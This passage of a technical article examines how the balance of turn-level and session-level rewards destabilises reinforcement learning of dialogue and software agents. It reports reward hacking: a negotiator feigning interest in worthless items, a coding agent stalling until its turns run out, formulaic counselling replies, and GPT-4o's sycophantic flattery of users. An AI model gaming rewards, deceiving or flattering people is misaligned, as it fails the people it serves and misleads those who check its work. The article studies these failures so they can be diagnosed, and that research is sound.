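$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{session}}} \propto \rho^{-1/2}$$

For example, if three of a call's twelve replies affect the sale, $\rho$ is 0.25. The disadvantage of sharing one advantage across all replies is then twice as large as in a call with only those three replies. Averaging over $n$ times as many calls improves the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so making up for the nine routine replies takes four times as many calls. A long call in which every reply matters doesn't have this added disadvantage, so GRPO can compete with PPO there without needing a value model.

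This law gives an upper limit, because routine turns add less noise when the agent has nearly settled on one wording for them, and none in groups where all calls score the same. Pernot and Retault tested the law in an artificial environment with an adjustable $\rho$, and it explained 99.9% of the variation in the ratio over a fifty-fold range. They built the environment to fit the theory's assumptions, so the result confirms the algebra. The number of routine replies in a sales call remains unknown.

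The theory also assumes a single reward at the end. Once a designer adds turn-level rewards, hardly any reply is truly routine, since even a greeting's length changes the return slightly. But the sale reward's contribution to the greeting's advantage is still pure noise, and this noise grows as the sale reward becomes larger relative to the turn-level rewards.

A decomposition by Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, a paper on agents that use tools, shows how badly a shared advantage can mislead. If $R$ is a session's return and $\mu$ the average return, then

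$$R - \mu = \big[R - Q(s_t,a_t)\big] + \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] + \big[V(s_t) - \mu\big]$$

The middle bracket is the true advantage of the reply, the left one is luck after the reply, and the right one is how promising the conversation already was. Suppose the café agent averages 2 points per call, and an interested owner has raised the expected return to 6. A clumsy reply lowers it to 4, but the owner buys anyway, for a return of 10. The reply's true advantage is −2, but the update uses $6 - 2 + 4 = 8$ and so reinforces the reply.

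Noise can also change a policy's parameters when the policy is learning nothing. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) proves that if updates are independent and average zero, the expected squared distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps. An agent could in principle drift this way until it writes worse than it did at the start. But Pernot and Retault measured slower learning, not collapse, so signal dilution explains wasted calls better than it explains sudden failure.

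### Dividing by a small standard deviation

*RAGEN-2* also gives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update. It assumes that each observed reward is the true average reward for that session plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Such noise arises, for instance, when a judge model gives the same call a slightly different score each time. For $K$ sessions from one starting prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{g} - g\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{RV}}\cdot\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$$

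Here $\hat{g}$ is the update from this group, $g$ is its average over many groups, RV is the variance of the observed rewards, and $s$ is the gradient of a session's log-probability. RV includes the noise variance $\sigma^2$, so $\sigma^2/\mathrm{RV}$ is the fraction of it due to noise and is at most 1.

Suppose a judge scores whole café calls with a noise variance of 0.09. Early in training, the calls differ a lot in true quality, with a variance of 0.91, so RV is 1 and noise makes up 9% of it. Later the calls become alike and the true variance falls to 0.01, so RV is 0.10 and noise makes up 90% of it. With eight calls, the lower bound rises tenfold, from 0.011 to 0.113 times $\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$, although the judge's noise has not changed. The bound can rise no higher than 0.125 times $\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$.

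The division magnifies signal and noise by the same factor within a group, so it does its damage when a batch combines groups. A group whose differences are 90% noise then gets as much weight as one whose differences are 9% noise.

Wang and colleagues tested how much an agent can learn from groups whose rewards vary little. They trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban. At each step, they sorted the starting positions by how much their rewards varied and trained each copy on a different quarter. The copies trained on the two quarters with the most variation reached success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two.

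Sokoban's reward resembles the café agent's. Solving the puzzle earns 10 points, pushing a box onto a target earns 1, and each move subtracts 0.1. In the two quarters with the least spread, rewards varied too little for a group to contain both solved and unsolved puzzles. Those copies therefore learned only from the small rewards, like the café agent in groups where nobody buys. But such groups may also contain puzzles that are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from noise.

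Removing the division did not help in *RAGEN-2*. Dr. GRPO, which leaves it out, reached an average peak success rate of 55.8% over four tasks, compared with 67.5% for GRPO. Nearly all of the gap came from FrozenLake, where Dr. GRPO peaked at 23.2% and GRPO at 70.9%. Peak scores don't show whether training later collapsed, but these results are evidence against the division being the main problem in general.

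### From the echo trap to template collapse

*RAGEN-2* revised the earlier paper's account of the echo trap, which described a loss of variety in which the model repeats itself. It found that a model's reasoning can stay varied for any one input yet no longer depend on the input, and called this template collapse. A sales agent in this state might word its pitch to café owners in twenty ways, yet make the same pitch to an owner worried about fees as to one tied to a bank's contract.

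Researchers usually track variety by entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's output is. The entropy of the reasoning $Z$ over all inputs $X$ splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies for a given input, and the mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. Template collapse lowers only the mutual information. Wang and colleagues estimated it by testing whether the model's probabilities could identify which input had produced each piece of reasoning. Across runs, one version of this estimate had a modest correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

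*RAGEN* had blamed the reinforcement of shortcuts and treated shrinking reward spread as an early sign. *RAGEN-2* instead proposed that the shrinking spread is itself the cause. When rewards in a group hardly differ, the task part of the update becomes weak. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus that many developers add keep their full strength and push in the same way whatever the input, so they gradually erase the differences between replies to different inputs. This argument applies most directly to advantages without the division, since dividing restores their size. However, when Wang and colleagues measured the gradients under more than one algorithm, the task part grew with the reward spread each time and the other part stayed flat.

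They discarded the groups with the least variance before each update. This filter raised the average peak success rate by 6.9 points with PPO and 3.7 with GRPO, although GRPO lost 3 points on FrozenLake. When they made FrozenLake's ice so slippery that at least 80% of a move's outcome was random, the filter stopped helping because the variance then reflected luck. A simulated café owner who buys on a whim would cause the same problem. Neither paper varied the size of the small rewards relative to the large one, so both provide only indirect evidence about the balance between them.

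### Small rewards that take over

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides a more direct test. Wang trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO, mainly on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. Success earned 10 points and failure 0. At each step the agent also predicted simple features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The agent received an extra reward of 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step. These extra rewards add up to at most 0.1 points over an episode, a hundredth of the reward for success, so they look harmless.

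In a group where every attempt fails, however, the success reward doesn't vary. Let $s_i$ be the total change in attempt $i$'s prediction score and $\lambda$ the coefficient, here 0.1. If the predictions account for nearly all the remaining spread, GRPO's advantage becomes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda\bar{s}}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

The division in normalisation cancels the extra reward's coefficient, so lowering the coefficient doesn't weaken the reward's effect. The effect was especially strong in these runs because the software normalised the rewards of all steps in a group together, up to 200 values at a time. In groups with no success, advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

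Eleven runs kept the extra reward throughout, divided by the group's standard deviation and had no other safeguard, such as discarding groups without a success. All of them collapsed. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate reached 34.4% at training step 25, began to fall around step 45 and was zero by step 85. By the end, the agents predicted perfectly, used all 50 steps available to them and completed no tasks. They had settled where nothing changed. Wang compares this to a thought experiment in which a creature avoids all surprise by staying in a dark room. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference.

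Wang then changed one component at a time. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate over the last six checks during training.

| Training setup | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO, success reward only | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward added | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward added, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Success reward only, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
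| Prediction reward added, groups with no success discarded | 39.6% |
| Random reward of equal variance added | 23.4% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward then brought no benefit. Comparison with a random reward separates the effect of noise from the effect of pursuing the wrong goal. Adding a random reward, which an agent can't learn to increase, lowered success by 26 points but not to zero. The agent could increase the prediction reward, and that reward drove the policy away from the task entirely.

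The decline reinforces itself, because fewer successes mean more groups in which only the small reward varies. The same could happen to the café agent, whose turn-level rewards gain influence when its sale rate falls. But the decline would reinforce itself only if the replies that earn turn-level rewards make sales less likely. If good style also helps to sell, the early groups without a sale may even be useful. Once success reaches zero, every attempt gets the same success reward, so that reward gives no training signal. When Wang removed the division 70 steps after a collapse, success stayed at zero in all eleven later checks.

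Results from other algorithms fit this explanation. PPO, REINFORCE++ and a variant that compares each attempt with the average of the others, without dividing by the group's standard deviation, did not collapse under the same extra reward. GiGPO, which groups individual steps but does divide by the group's standard deviation, collapsed. On WebShop, the extra reward cut success from 60.4% to 1.0% in an easy version and from 29.2% to 0.5% in a hard one. WebShop scores are continuous, so a group can lose the useful variation in its scores even if not all its attempts fail.

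The eleven collapses occurred across different model sizes, coefficients, group sizes and ways of grouping. The baseline in the table had three random seeds and the collapsing setup had two, but most of the other variants had one, so small differences between the variants that didn't collapse mean little. The difference between about 50% and zero is too large and too consistent to be chance. It is less clear how far this result carries over to dialogue, since Wang used one model family, one kind of prediction reward and no conversations. A dialogue agent that normalises one total per call would also have smaller advantages than those in Wang's runs.

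### Predicting rewards of very different sizes

PPO avoids comparisons within a group, but its value model must predict a return that combines both rewards. Training penalises squared errors, so it mainly corrects errors about the sale, whose reward varies far more than the café agent's turn-level totals. If the value model misjudges the chance of a sale by ten percentage points, its prediction is off by 1 point, as much as a good reply earns. If the predictions before and after a reply have independent errors of this size, the one-step estimate $\delta_t$ is typically off by about 1.4 points, enough to hide the reply's own reward.

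Longer conversations make this problem worse. Jiang and colleagues, who train dialogue agents by letting one model play every participant, observe that ordinary PPO treats a conversation as one very long string of tokens and that its advantages become noisier as the number of turns grows. A developer can reduce the noise with a smaller $\lambda$ in GAE, but then relies more on the value model. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, the one-step error at a sale 100 tokens away gets a weight of only 0.6%, so nearly all information about the sale has to pass through a chain of value predictions. If the steps are whole turns, an outcome five turns away still gets a weight of 77%, which makes the two-stage estimate that Jiang and colleagues use attractive.

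Jiang and colleagues experiment on dialogue but don't test rewards of different sizes. In SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a car, each participant gets one score at the end. In the party game Werewolf, the reward depends on which side wins. The trained agents improved in both, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. But the paper reports no comparison with ordinary PPO. The researchers also started from supervised training, filtered out poor turns and stopped runs early, so we can't credit the two-stage estimate alone for the stable training.

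Other experiments suggest that a value model helps when outcomes are predictable. In *RAGEN*, PPO collapsed later than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban, while GRPO was more stable on FrozenLake, where random slips make returns hard to predict. Pernot and Retault similarly derive that turn-level advantages help only while the variance of the value model's errors stays below the decision density. The closest test of unequal reward sizes is Wang's PPO run with rewards of 10 and 0.1, which ended at 37.5% success. It didn't collapse, but it was a single run with no matching PPO baseline, so we can't tell whether the extra reward did any harm. Errors in the value model have the least direct evidence of the explanations considered here.

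### Similar symptoms with other causes

Training can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the balance of rewards. Li and colleagues describe two that get worse as sessions grow longer.

A mismatch between the contexts used for sampling and for training can also make training unstable, and changing the reward weights wouldn't fix it. To save space, an agent may be given only a summary of a long conversation when it writes a reply, while the training program later computes the probability of that reply from the full transcript. PPO's ratio $\rho_t$ then compares probabilities from two different contexts, so it can differ from 1 before the policy has changed. This biases the update and may trigger unnecessary clipping.

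Instability also arises when sessions run in parallel. Short sessions finish early and are used to update the policy while long sessions are still in progress, so the long ones come from an outdated policy. PPO clips the ratio of new to old probability for each token separately, which can miss a large change in the whole session. If every token in a 500-token session has become 1% more probable, each ratio is 1.01, well below the usual upper limit of 1.2, but the probability of the whole session has risen about 145-fold.

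Li and colleagues address both problems, along with credit shared across turns, by training on the last turn first and working backwards. At each turn they sample several continuations from the same point and train on exactly the context the agent saw. On tool-using tasks this improved results by 21.5% over methods that compute one advantage per session and by 10.8% over turn-level methods. Because the method addresses all three problems at once, these gains don't show how much of the instability came from credit assignment, the only one of the three that involves the reward.

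Success can collapse to zero even without a second reward. Wang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the same success reward and an additional supervised loss for imitating correct predictions. Two of three seeds ended at zero success, while the third reached 85%, compared with 45% for the model trained on the success reward alone.

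## How agents exploit each side of an unbalanced reward

Reward hacking can look like successful training because the measured reward keeps rising. When the session-level reward dominates, an agent may reach the outcome through behavior that turn-level rewards were meant to prevent. The café agent might repeat its offer until the owner gives in. When turn-level rewards dominate, the agent may collect them and neglect the outcome, for example by chatting pleasantly without ever asking for the sale.

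An imbalance is only one possible cause of such behaviour. To find the cause, a designer can compare the total reward of a bad session with that of a good one. If the good session scores higher but the agent almost never produces one, the main reward is too sparse to learn from. If the bad session scores as high or higher, the designer can check whether different weights would make the good session score higher. If they would, the scale of the rewards is wrong. Otherwise, the rewards are badly specified, because they encourage the wrong behaviour or leave out something the designer cares about.

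### Negotiation agents that drifted away from English

A session-level reward dominates most when there is no turn-level reward at all. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to negotiate how to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own point values for the items, which added up to 10 for the whole set, and could not see the other's. Its reward was the total value of the items it got, or 0 if the two failed to agree. The reward did not depend on how the agents wrote.

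The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people and then practised by reinforcement learning. When the researchers updated both agents, the agents' messages diverged from human language. SlashGear's *Facebook's AIs Made Their Own Language, But Researchers Killed It* quotes a message that begins "Balls have zero to me to me to me". According to a Facebook spokesperson in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, the researchers ended the experiment simply because they had not set out to study invented languages, though headlines called it a shutdown. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) calls the effect language drift and links it to rewards that don't depend on language, such as a success score.

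To counter the drift, Lewis and colleagues froze one of the two agents, so that the other always practised against a partner that wrote like a person, and added one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates. The messages stayed readable, but the trained agent learned to beat its frozen partner rather than to negotiate. It averaged 7.1 points against the partner's 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.3, slightly less than the 4.7 of an agent trained only to imitate, and it reached a deal in 67.3% of negotiations, compared with 76.5% for the imitating agent.

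A stronger version also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each reply. It reached a deal in 94.4% of negotiations with the frozen partner but in only 57.2% with people. Lewis and colleagues noticed that agents trained or steered toward the deal value often rephrased the same demand at every turn. The frozen partner tended to give in, while people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The stronger agent would also open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated people. It sometimes feigned interest in a worthless item so that it could concede it later.

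*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) repeated the negotiation experiment and measured the damage. It added a second task from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which people ask about trains, hotels and the like. In that task, a script set the session-level reward by checking whether the agent had supplied the requested information. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats every word as an action, with the paper's alternative, latent actions.

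| Task and measure | Ordinary method, before → after | Latent actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation: average reward | 3.75 → 7.61 | 2.65 → 7.27 |
| Negotiation: different replies used | 109 → 5 | 58 → 202 |
| MultiWOZ: success rate | 61.0% → 79.1% | 57.4% → 79.2% |
| MultiWOZ: BLEU | 18.9 → 1.4 | 19.1 → 12.8 |

After ordinary training, the negotiator got through all the test scenarios with five different replies. It had learned that insisting on the hat and the ball several times would make the simulated partner agree. On MultiWOZ, the agent strung together train numbers, places and days, which satisfied the script. BLEU measures how closely a reply's wording matches what a person wrote at the same point in the dialogue, and a score of 1.4 means almost nothing matched.

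With latent actions, the model first picks a code for what to communicate, and a separate decoder turns the code into words. Reinforcement learning updates only the part that picks the code, so it can't change the decoder's wording of a given code. Zhao and colleagues also tried mixing supervised updates into ordinary reinforcement learning on MultiWOZ, which improved the language but limited the success rate.

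These failures came from faulty specifications, which differed between the tasks, rather than from sparse rewards. Before reinforcement learning, the ordinary negotiator already reached a deal 59% of the time, and the MultiWOZ agent succeeded in 61% of dialogues. A designer couldn't have fixed the problem by reweighting either, since there was no second reward. The MultiWOZ script accepted lists of names as answers, and the user's next message came from a recorded dialogue whatever the agent wrote, so gibberish had no consequences. In the negotiations, the deal value was a sensible goal, but the simulated partner gave in too easily. A turn-level penalty for repetition, which Yang and colleagues include for their sales agents, might have discouraged the five-reply strategy. But Zhao and colleagues kept the same reward and eliminated the strategy by restricting what training could change.

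### Service agents that hand out vouchers

A session-level reward can also leave out how much compensation and dialogue an agent uses to reach an outcome. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents at the delivery company Meituan to handle complaints about cold, late or missing food. The agents can apologise, ask questions, explain, or issue a voucher. Gao and colleagues call a resolved complaint a "false success" if the agent gave needless compensation or drew out the dialogue. They argue that you can't identify these cases from the success rate alone. They don't count false successes directly, but they report how often each agent issues a voucher, with a limit of 30% of sessions.

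Their method adds a price for vouchers to the two usual rewards. The advantage of reply $t$ in session $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(R_{O,i} + R_{P,i,t} - \lambda\,\mathbb{I}(d_{i,t})\big)$$

$R_{O,i}$ is the simulated customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation. $\mathbb{I}(d_{i,t})$ is 1 if the reply issues a voucher and 0 otherwise, so $\lambda$ is the penalty for issuing a voucher. Norm normalises over all the turn rewards. $R_{P,i,t}$ is a judge model's score for the reply, based on principles such as fitting the stage of the conversation. In one example, an assistant offers an angry customer a $10 coupon before finding out who was at fault, and gets 0 on three of the four principles.

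The price changes during training. After step $k$, the method takes the difference $e_k$ between the current voucher rate and the limit, and updates

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}} + a\,e_k + b\,(e_1 + \dots + e_k) + c\,(e_k - e_{k-1})$$

This is a PID controller. It sets the price of vouchers from the current excess, the excess accumulated so far and the latest change in the excess, weighted by the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ respectively. The price rises when the agent overspends and falls when it stays below the limit, but it always remains between 0 and a fixed maximum.

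The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the harder of two test settings, where more of the simulated customers were uncooperative.

| Training | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Sessions with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good service dialogues only | 2.00 | 41.7% |
| Turn-level rewards only | 2.42 | 41.2% |
| Both rewards, no price for vouchers | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Both rewards, fixed price | 2.52 | 24.6% |
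| Both rewards, price set by the controller | 2.74 | 30.8% |

The imitation baseline already gave out vouchers in 41.7% of sessions, compared with 38.8% after reinforcement learning on satisfaction. That training therefore didn't create the behavior and may have made it slightly less common, which is evidence against Gao and colleagues' interpretation that the agent was buying satisfaction with vouchers. The agent trained on turn-level rewards alone also kept giving them out, even though the judge's principles forbid premature compensation. Large models with no training for this job gave vouchers even more often. LongCat-Flash issued one in 93.3% of sessions and reached a satisfaction score of only 2.18.

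Tutoring models can take a similar shortcut even before any training on the outcome. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), two large general-purpose models raised students' success at solving problems the most, but often by giving the solution away. A session-level reward for solved problems would not discourage this existing habit.

The service agents' fault therefore comes mainly from how the reward was specified, since without the voucher penalty nothing in the session-level reward distinguished a cheap resolution from an expensive one. Sparse rewards were not a cause, because every session produced a satisfaction score. Once there is a penalty, its size matters. The fixed penalty pushed voucher use well below the limit and lowered satisfaction too, and a somewhat smaller one might have done better. With the controller, the designer does not have to search for the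 right size. In a separate comparison, the controller held the voucher rate at about 28% under a limit of 30%, and at about 20% under a limit of 20%.

However, the controller isn't exact. The 7-billion-parameter agent went slightly over the limit in the hard setting and reached 34.6% in the easier one, while a 14-billion-parameter agent stayed below 30% in both. The tests used 80 simulated customers and were repeated three times, so the satisfaction gap between 2.60 and 2.74 is not much larger than the variation between repeats. The penalty also applies only to vouchers, so drawn-out dialogues, the other kind of false success, have no penalty of their own.

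### A software agent that searched until its turns ran out

In the clearest experiment on dominant turn-level rewards, Sun, Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair software (*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, 2025). The model was given reports of real bugs and had up to 15 turns to search the files, edit them and submit a patch (a set of code changes). It first learned from about 3,000 sessions by the much larger DeepSeek-V3, then trained with GRPO for 100 steps.

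The outcome reward was 10 for a patch that passed the tests, 0 for a patch that failed them, −1 for an empty patch and −2 for never submitting. At each turn, the agent also earned 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.1 if the command ran, and 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the tool it chose. The agent could therefore earn up to 0.4 points in a turn and 6 in a full session without making any progress on the bug.

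Sun and colleagues compared two ways of combining these rewards. One adds them, and the other uses a gate, which counts the step rewards only if the outcome reward reaches a threshold. They set the threshold at 0, so the agent must submit a patch that changes something for its step rewards to count. (The paper's formula would also exclude an outcome of exactly 0, but its description and later threshold test don't.) The next table gives the totals for five kinds of session, assuming each turn earns the full 0.4.

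| Session | Outcome reward | Step rewards | Total, simple addition | Total with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never submits, 15 turns | −2 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Empty patch at turn 5 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Failing patch at turn 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Failing patch at turn 15 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Working patch at turn 5 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

When the session-level and turn-level rewards are simply added, an agent that stalls for 15 turns earns twice as much as one that makes an honest attempt at turn 5 and fails. Submitting ends the session and forfeits the rewards for any further turns, so a failed attempt earns more than stalling for 15 turns only if the agent submits after turn 10.

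The agent learned to stall. The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a test set of 500 real software faults.

| Training steps | Simple addition: submitted | Simple addition: changed the code | Gate: submitted | Gate: changed the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 19.6% | 47.6% | 19.6% |
| 25 | 19.4% | 6.6% | 67.0% | 23.8% |
| 50 | 12.4% | 4.6% | 79.0% | 22.2% |
| 75 | 9.0% | 4.0% | 93.8% | 22.4% |
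| 100 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 80.6% | 17.2% |

When the turn-level and outcome rewards were simply added, the total reward rose throughout training while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept running the search command grep until its turns ran out. In one session it repeatedly searched for a file whose location the fault report had already given. In another it viewed files, listed folders and printed settings, which are valid commands but could not repair anything. Sun and colleagues liken this stalling to the echo trap described in *RAGEN*. Submitting any useless edit at the last turn would have earned 2 points more than stalling did.

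Sun and colleagues blame a mixture of sparsity, scale and poorly chosen step rewards, and the total rewards help to separate these causes. A working patch at turn 5 earns 8 points more than stalling, so the reward function ranked success correctly. But the agent initially repaired only about one fault in 500, so about 98% of groups of eight sessions would contain no success and no session in them would earn the 10 points. Raising that reward to 100 would have changed very little, so sparsity explains why smaller rewards outweighed the largest one.

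About half of the early sessions ended without a submission, so the agent had plenty of chances to learn from the −2 penalty for not submitting. But the penalty was too small to offset the rewards from the extra turns. A penalty of −10 would have changed the total reward for stalling from 4 to −4. The step rewards also encouraged the agent to keep searching, because it earned them for any command that ran, whether or not the command helped. Sparse rewards alone would have left the agent without guidance, but would not have trained it to search forever.

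The gate prevented the collapse, but it didn't teach the agent to repair software. The success rate stayed at 0.2% at every check. The share of sessions in which the agent changed the code peaked early, then fell to 17.2%, below its starting point. The agent mainly learned to submit. At step 75, 71% of all sessions ended with an empty patch, compared with 28% before training. An empty patch scores −1 and no patch −2, so this is an improvement under the reward, even though an empty patch fixes nothing. It is less clear why the agent didn't make trivial edits, which would have unlocked the step rewards.

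The paper's summary reports the gains as 93.8% submitted and 23.8% changed, but the first figure comes from the checkpoint at step 75 and the second from step 25. A second test, on 50 Linux kernel crashes, had similar results. The share of submissions fell from 22% to 0% with simple addition and rose to 84% with the gate, and neither agent fixed any crashes.

Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold. At −2, step rewards always counted, and submissions and code changes both fell to zero after 75 steps. At −1, the agent had to submit something to collect its step rewards. At 10, it had to repair the fault, so the step rewards almost never counted, but submissions still rose, although more slowly than at −1. The graded penalties were therefore enough to teach the agent to submit, and the step rewards sped this up when they depended on submitting.

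How far this applies to dialogue is uncertain. A café agent that earns 1 point per clean reply has a similar incentive, since twelve clean replies without a sale earn as much as two clean replies followed by a sale. But unlike in the coding task, the owner can hang up, and an agent that sells in 5% of its calls has far more successes to learn from.

The same exploit appears in other tasks when designers reward agents for each turn. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions about long videos by requesting frames over several turns. In one experiment, it received a reward of 0.2 per turn whether or not its final answer was right. Training became highly unstable, and the agent ended up writing just enough valid syntax to reach the next turn before giving a random answer.

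Frequent rewards aren't harmful in themselves. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a text game and varied how often it was rewarded for intermediate steps towards the goal. With PPO, the model scored 0.41 when rewarded only for finishing the game, 0.29 with a reward about every three steps, and 0.58 with one at nearly every step. With RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, it scored 0.35 with the sparse reward and 0.55 with either denser one. Denser rewards helped in three of the four cases, presumably because they were tied to progress in the game and not just to valid commands. The exception was the PPO score of 0.29, which was no better than before training.

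### Turn-level rewards that fail on their own

An agent can also exploit a turn-level reward that is its only reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling agent on the score of a reward model, a network that had learned from psychologists' judgements which of two replies they would prefer. They measured the agent's quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

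By the end of training, about 60% of the agent's replies to new conversations began with "Okay", and many ended with a question offering two options. A single reply like this does no harm, but a counsellor who always talks this way sounds scripted. On MindEval, the rating for natural, unformulaic language dropped the most.

Baldo and colleagues then let the agent hold conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, and used the average reply score as the reward. Averaging removes the incentive to prolong a session, and the reward model now received the agent's earlier replies, so it might have penalized repetition. The MindEval score still rose and then fell. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so that step can't have magnified trivial differences in reward. The most likely cause of the fall is therefore the reward itself, and no choice of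 weights would have fixed it.

Correcting the known flaws didn't help for long. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs that showed which habits to penalize, but the agent then developed mostly different habits. A second language model that monitored training and wrote new penalties as habits appeared worked better, with a final MindEval score of 3.80. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports similar trouble with a small judge model. The trained model got high scores with very long replies and unnecessary confirmations and questions, and adding a reward based on length led to other hacks.

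If an agent trained on both session-level and turn-level rewards becomes wordy and formulaic, the turn-level reward may be weighted too heavily, or it may be a poor measure of a good reply. Training an agent on the turn-level reward alone can help tell these apart. If an independent measure of reply quality also falls in that run, lowering the reward's weight will slow the decline but won't fix the reward itself.

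### A user-feedback reward in ChatGPT

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is an example of mixed rewards, though these were not divided into turn-level and session-level rewards. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began to withdraw it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

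OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights shape the result. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

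The feedback signal dominated the update, though less than in the software agent, where the main reward had almost no effect. If OpenAI's account is right, scale was part of the problem, because giving the same feedback signal a smaller weight would have left the primary reward dominant. Specification was also part of it, since users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), emphasized this second problem, saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Neither statement suggests that the primary reward was sparse.

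The evidence here is weaker than in the experiments above. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report the reward weights, measurements of each signal's influence, or a comparison with a model trained without the feedback signal. The other changes may have contributed as much as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

According to its account, OpenAI went ahead with the release because its automated tests looked good and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. None of the automated tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company overruled them because of the trial. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the agreeableness that the new training signal had encouraged could also have improved the trial's results.

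## Checks that reveal the failure during training

An agent's total reward can rise while its sales fall, so a plot of the total can hide an imbalance. The checks below are in the order a developer would need them, starting with a sample of calls before training and ending with judges not used in training.

### Before training: sample the starting policy

The developer first runs the untrained agent against the user simulator, with the group size and sampling settings that training will use. Sixty-four simulated café owners with eight calls each give 512 calls. For each call, the log should contain the transcript and every reward component before weighting or adding. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends also logging the version of the reward code. The developer can then rescore old calls after changing a reward.

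The reward code needs its own test, because a faulty reward looks like a policy that fails to learn. Verma suggests trying it on good, bad and near-miss examples written by hand. For the café, these might include a sale after five identical pitches, a polite call without a sale, and a call where the owner says "sure, sign me up" sarcastically. Verma also warns that the training software silently counts the reward as 0 when the reward function returns no value.

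The log then records each reward's spread within groups, its influence on the advantage (from the formula given earlier), and the share of groups in which the session-level reward is the same for every call. *SCOPE-RL* defines the effective gradient ratio as the remaining share, the fraction of prompts whose rewards vary. In the café example, this ratio has to be computed from the sale reward alone. Turn-level totals almost always differ a little, so the ratio for the summed reward would be close to 1 even if nobody ever bought anything.

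At a sale rate of 2%, the 512 calls would contain about ten sales. That is enough to show that most groups have no sales, but too few to show whether sales and good replies are correlated. If there are no sales in the 512 calls, the true rate is probably below 0.6%. This estimate uses the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of calls, which assumes that the calls are independent.

*G3PO* (2026), which tests its method on mathematics problems, uses the inversion rate to check whether a secondary reward overrides the main one. Each correct answer is paired with each incorrect answer in the same group, and the inversion rate is the share of pairs in which the incorrect answer gets the larger advantage. In the group of eight calls described earlier, two sales and six refusals make 12 pairs, and none is inverted when a sale earns 10 points. If a sale earned only 1 point, four pairs would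 be inverted, so the update would favour some polite refusals over clumsy sales. The inversion rate can't be computed for groups without a sale, where turn-level rewards dominate completely, so it needs to be read alongside the share of such groups.

### Halve and double the session-level reward

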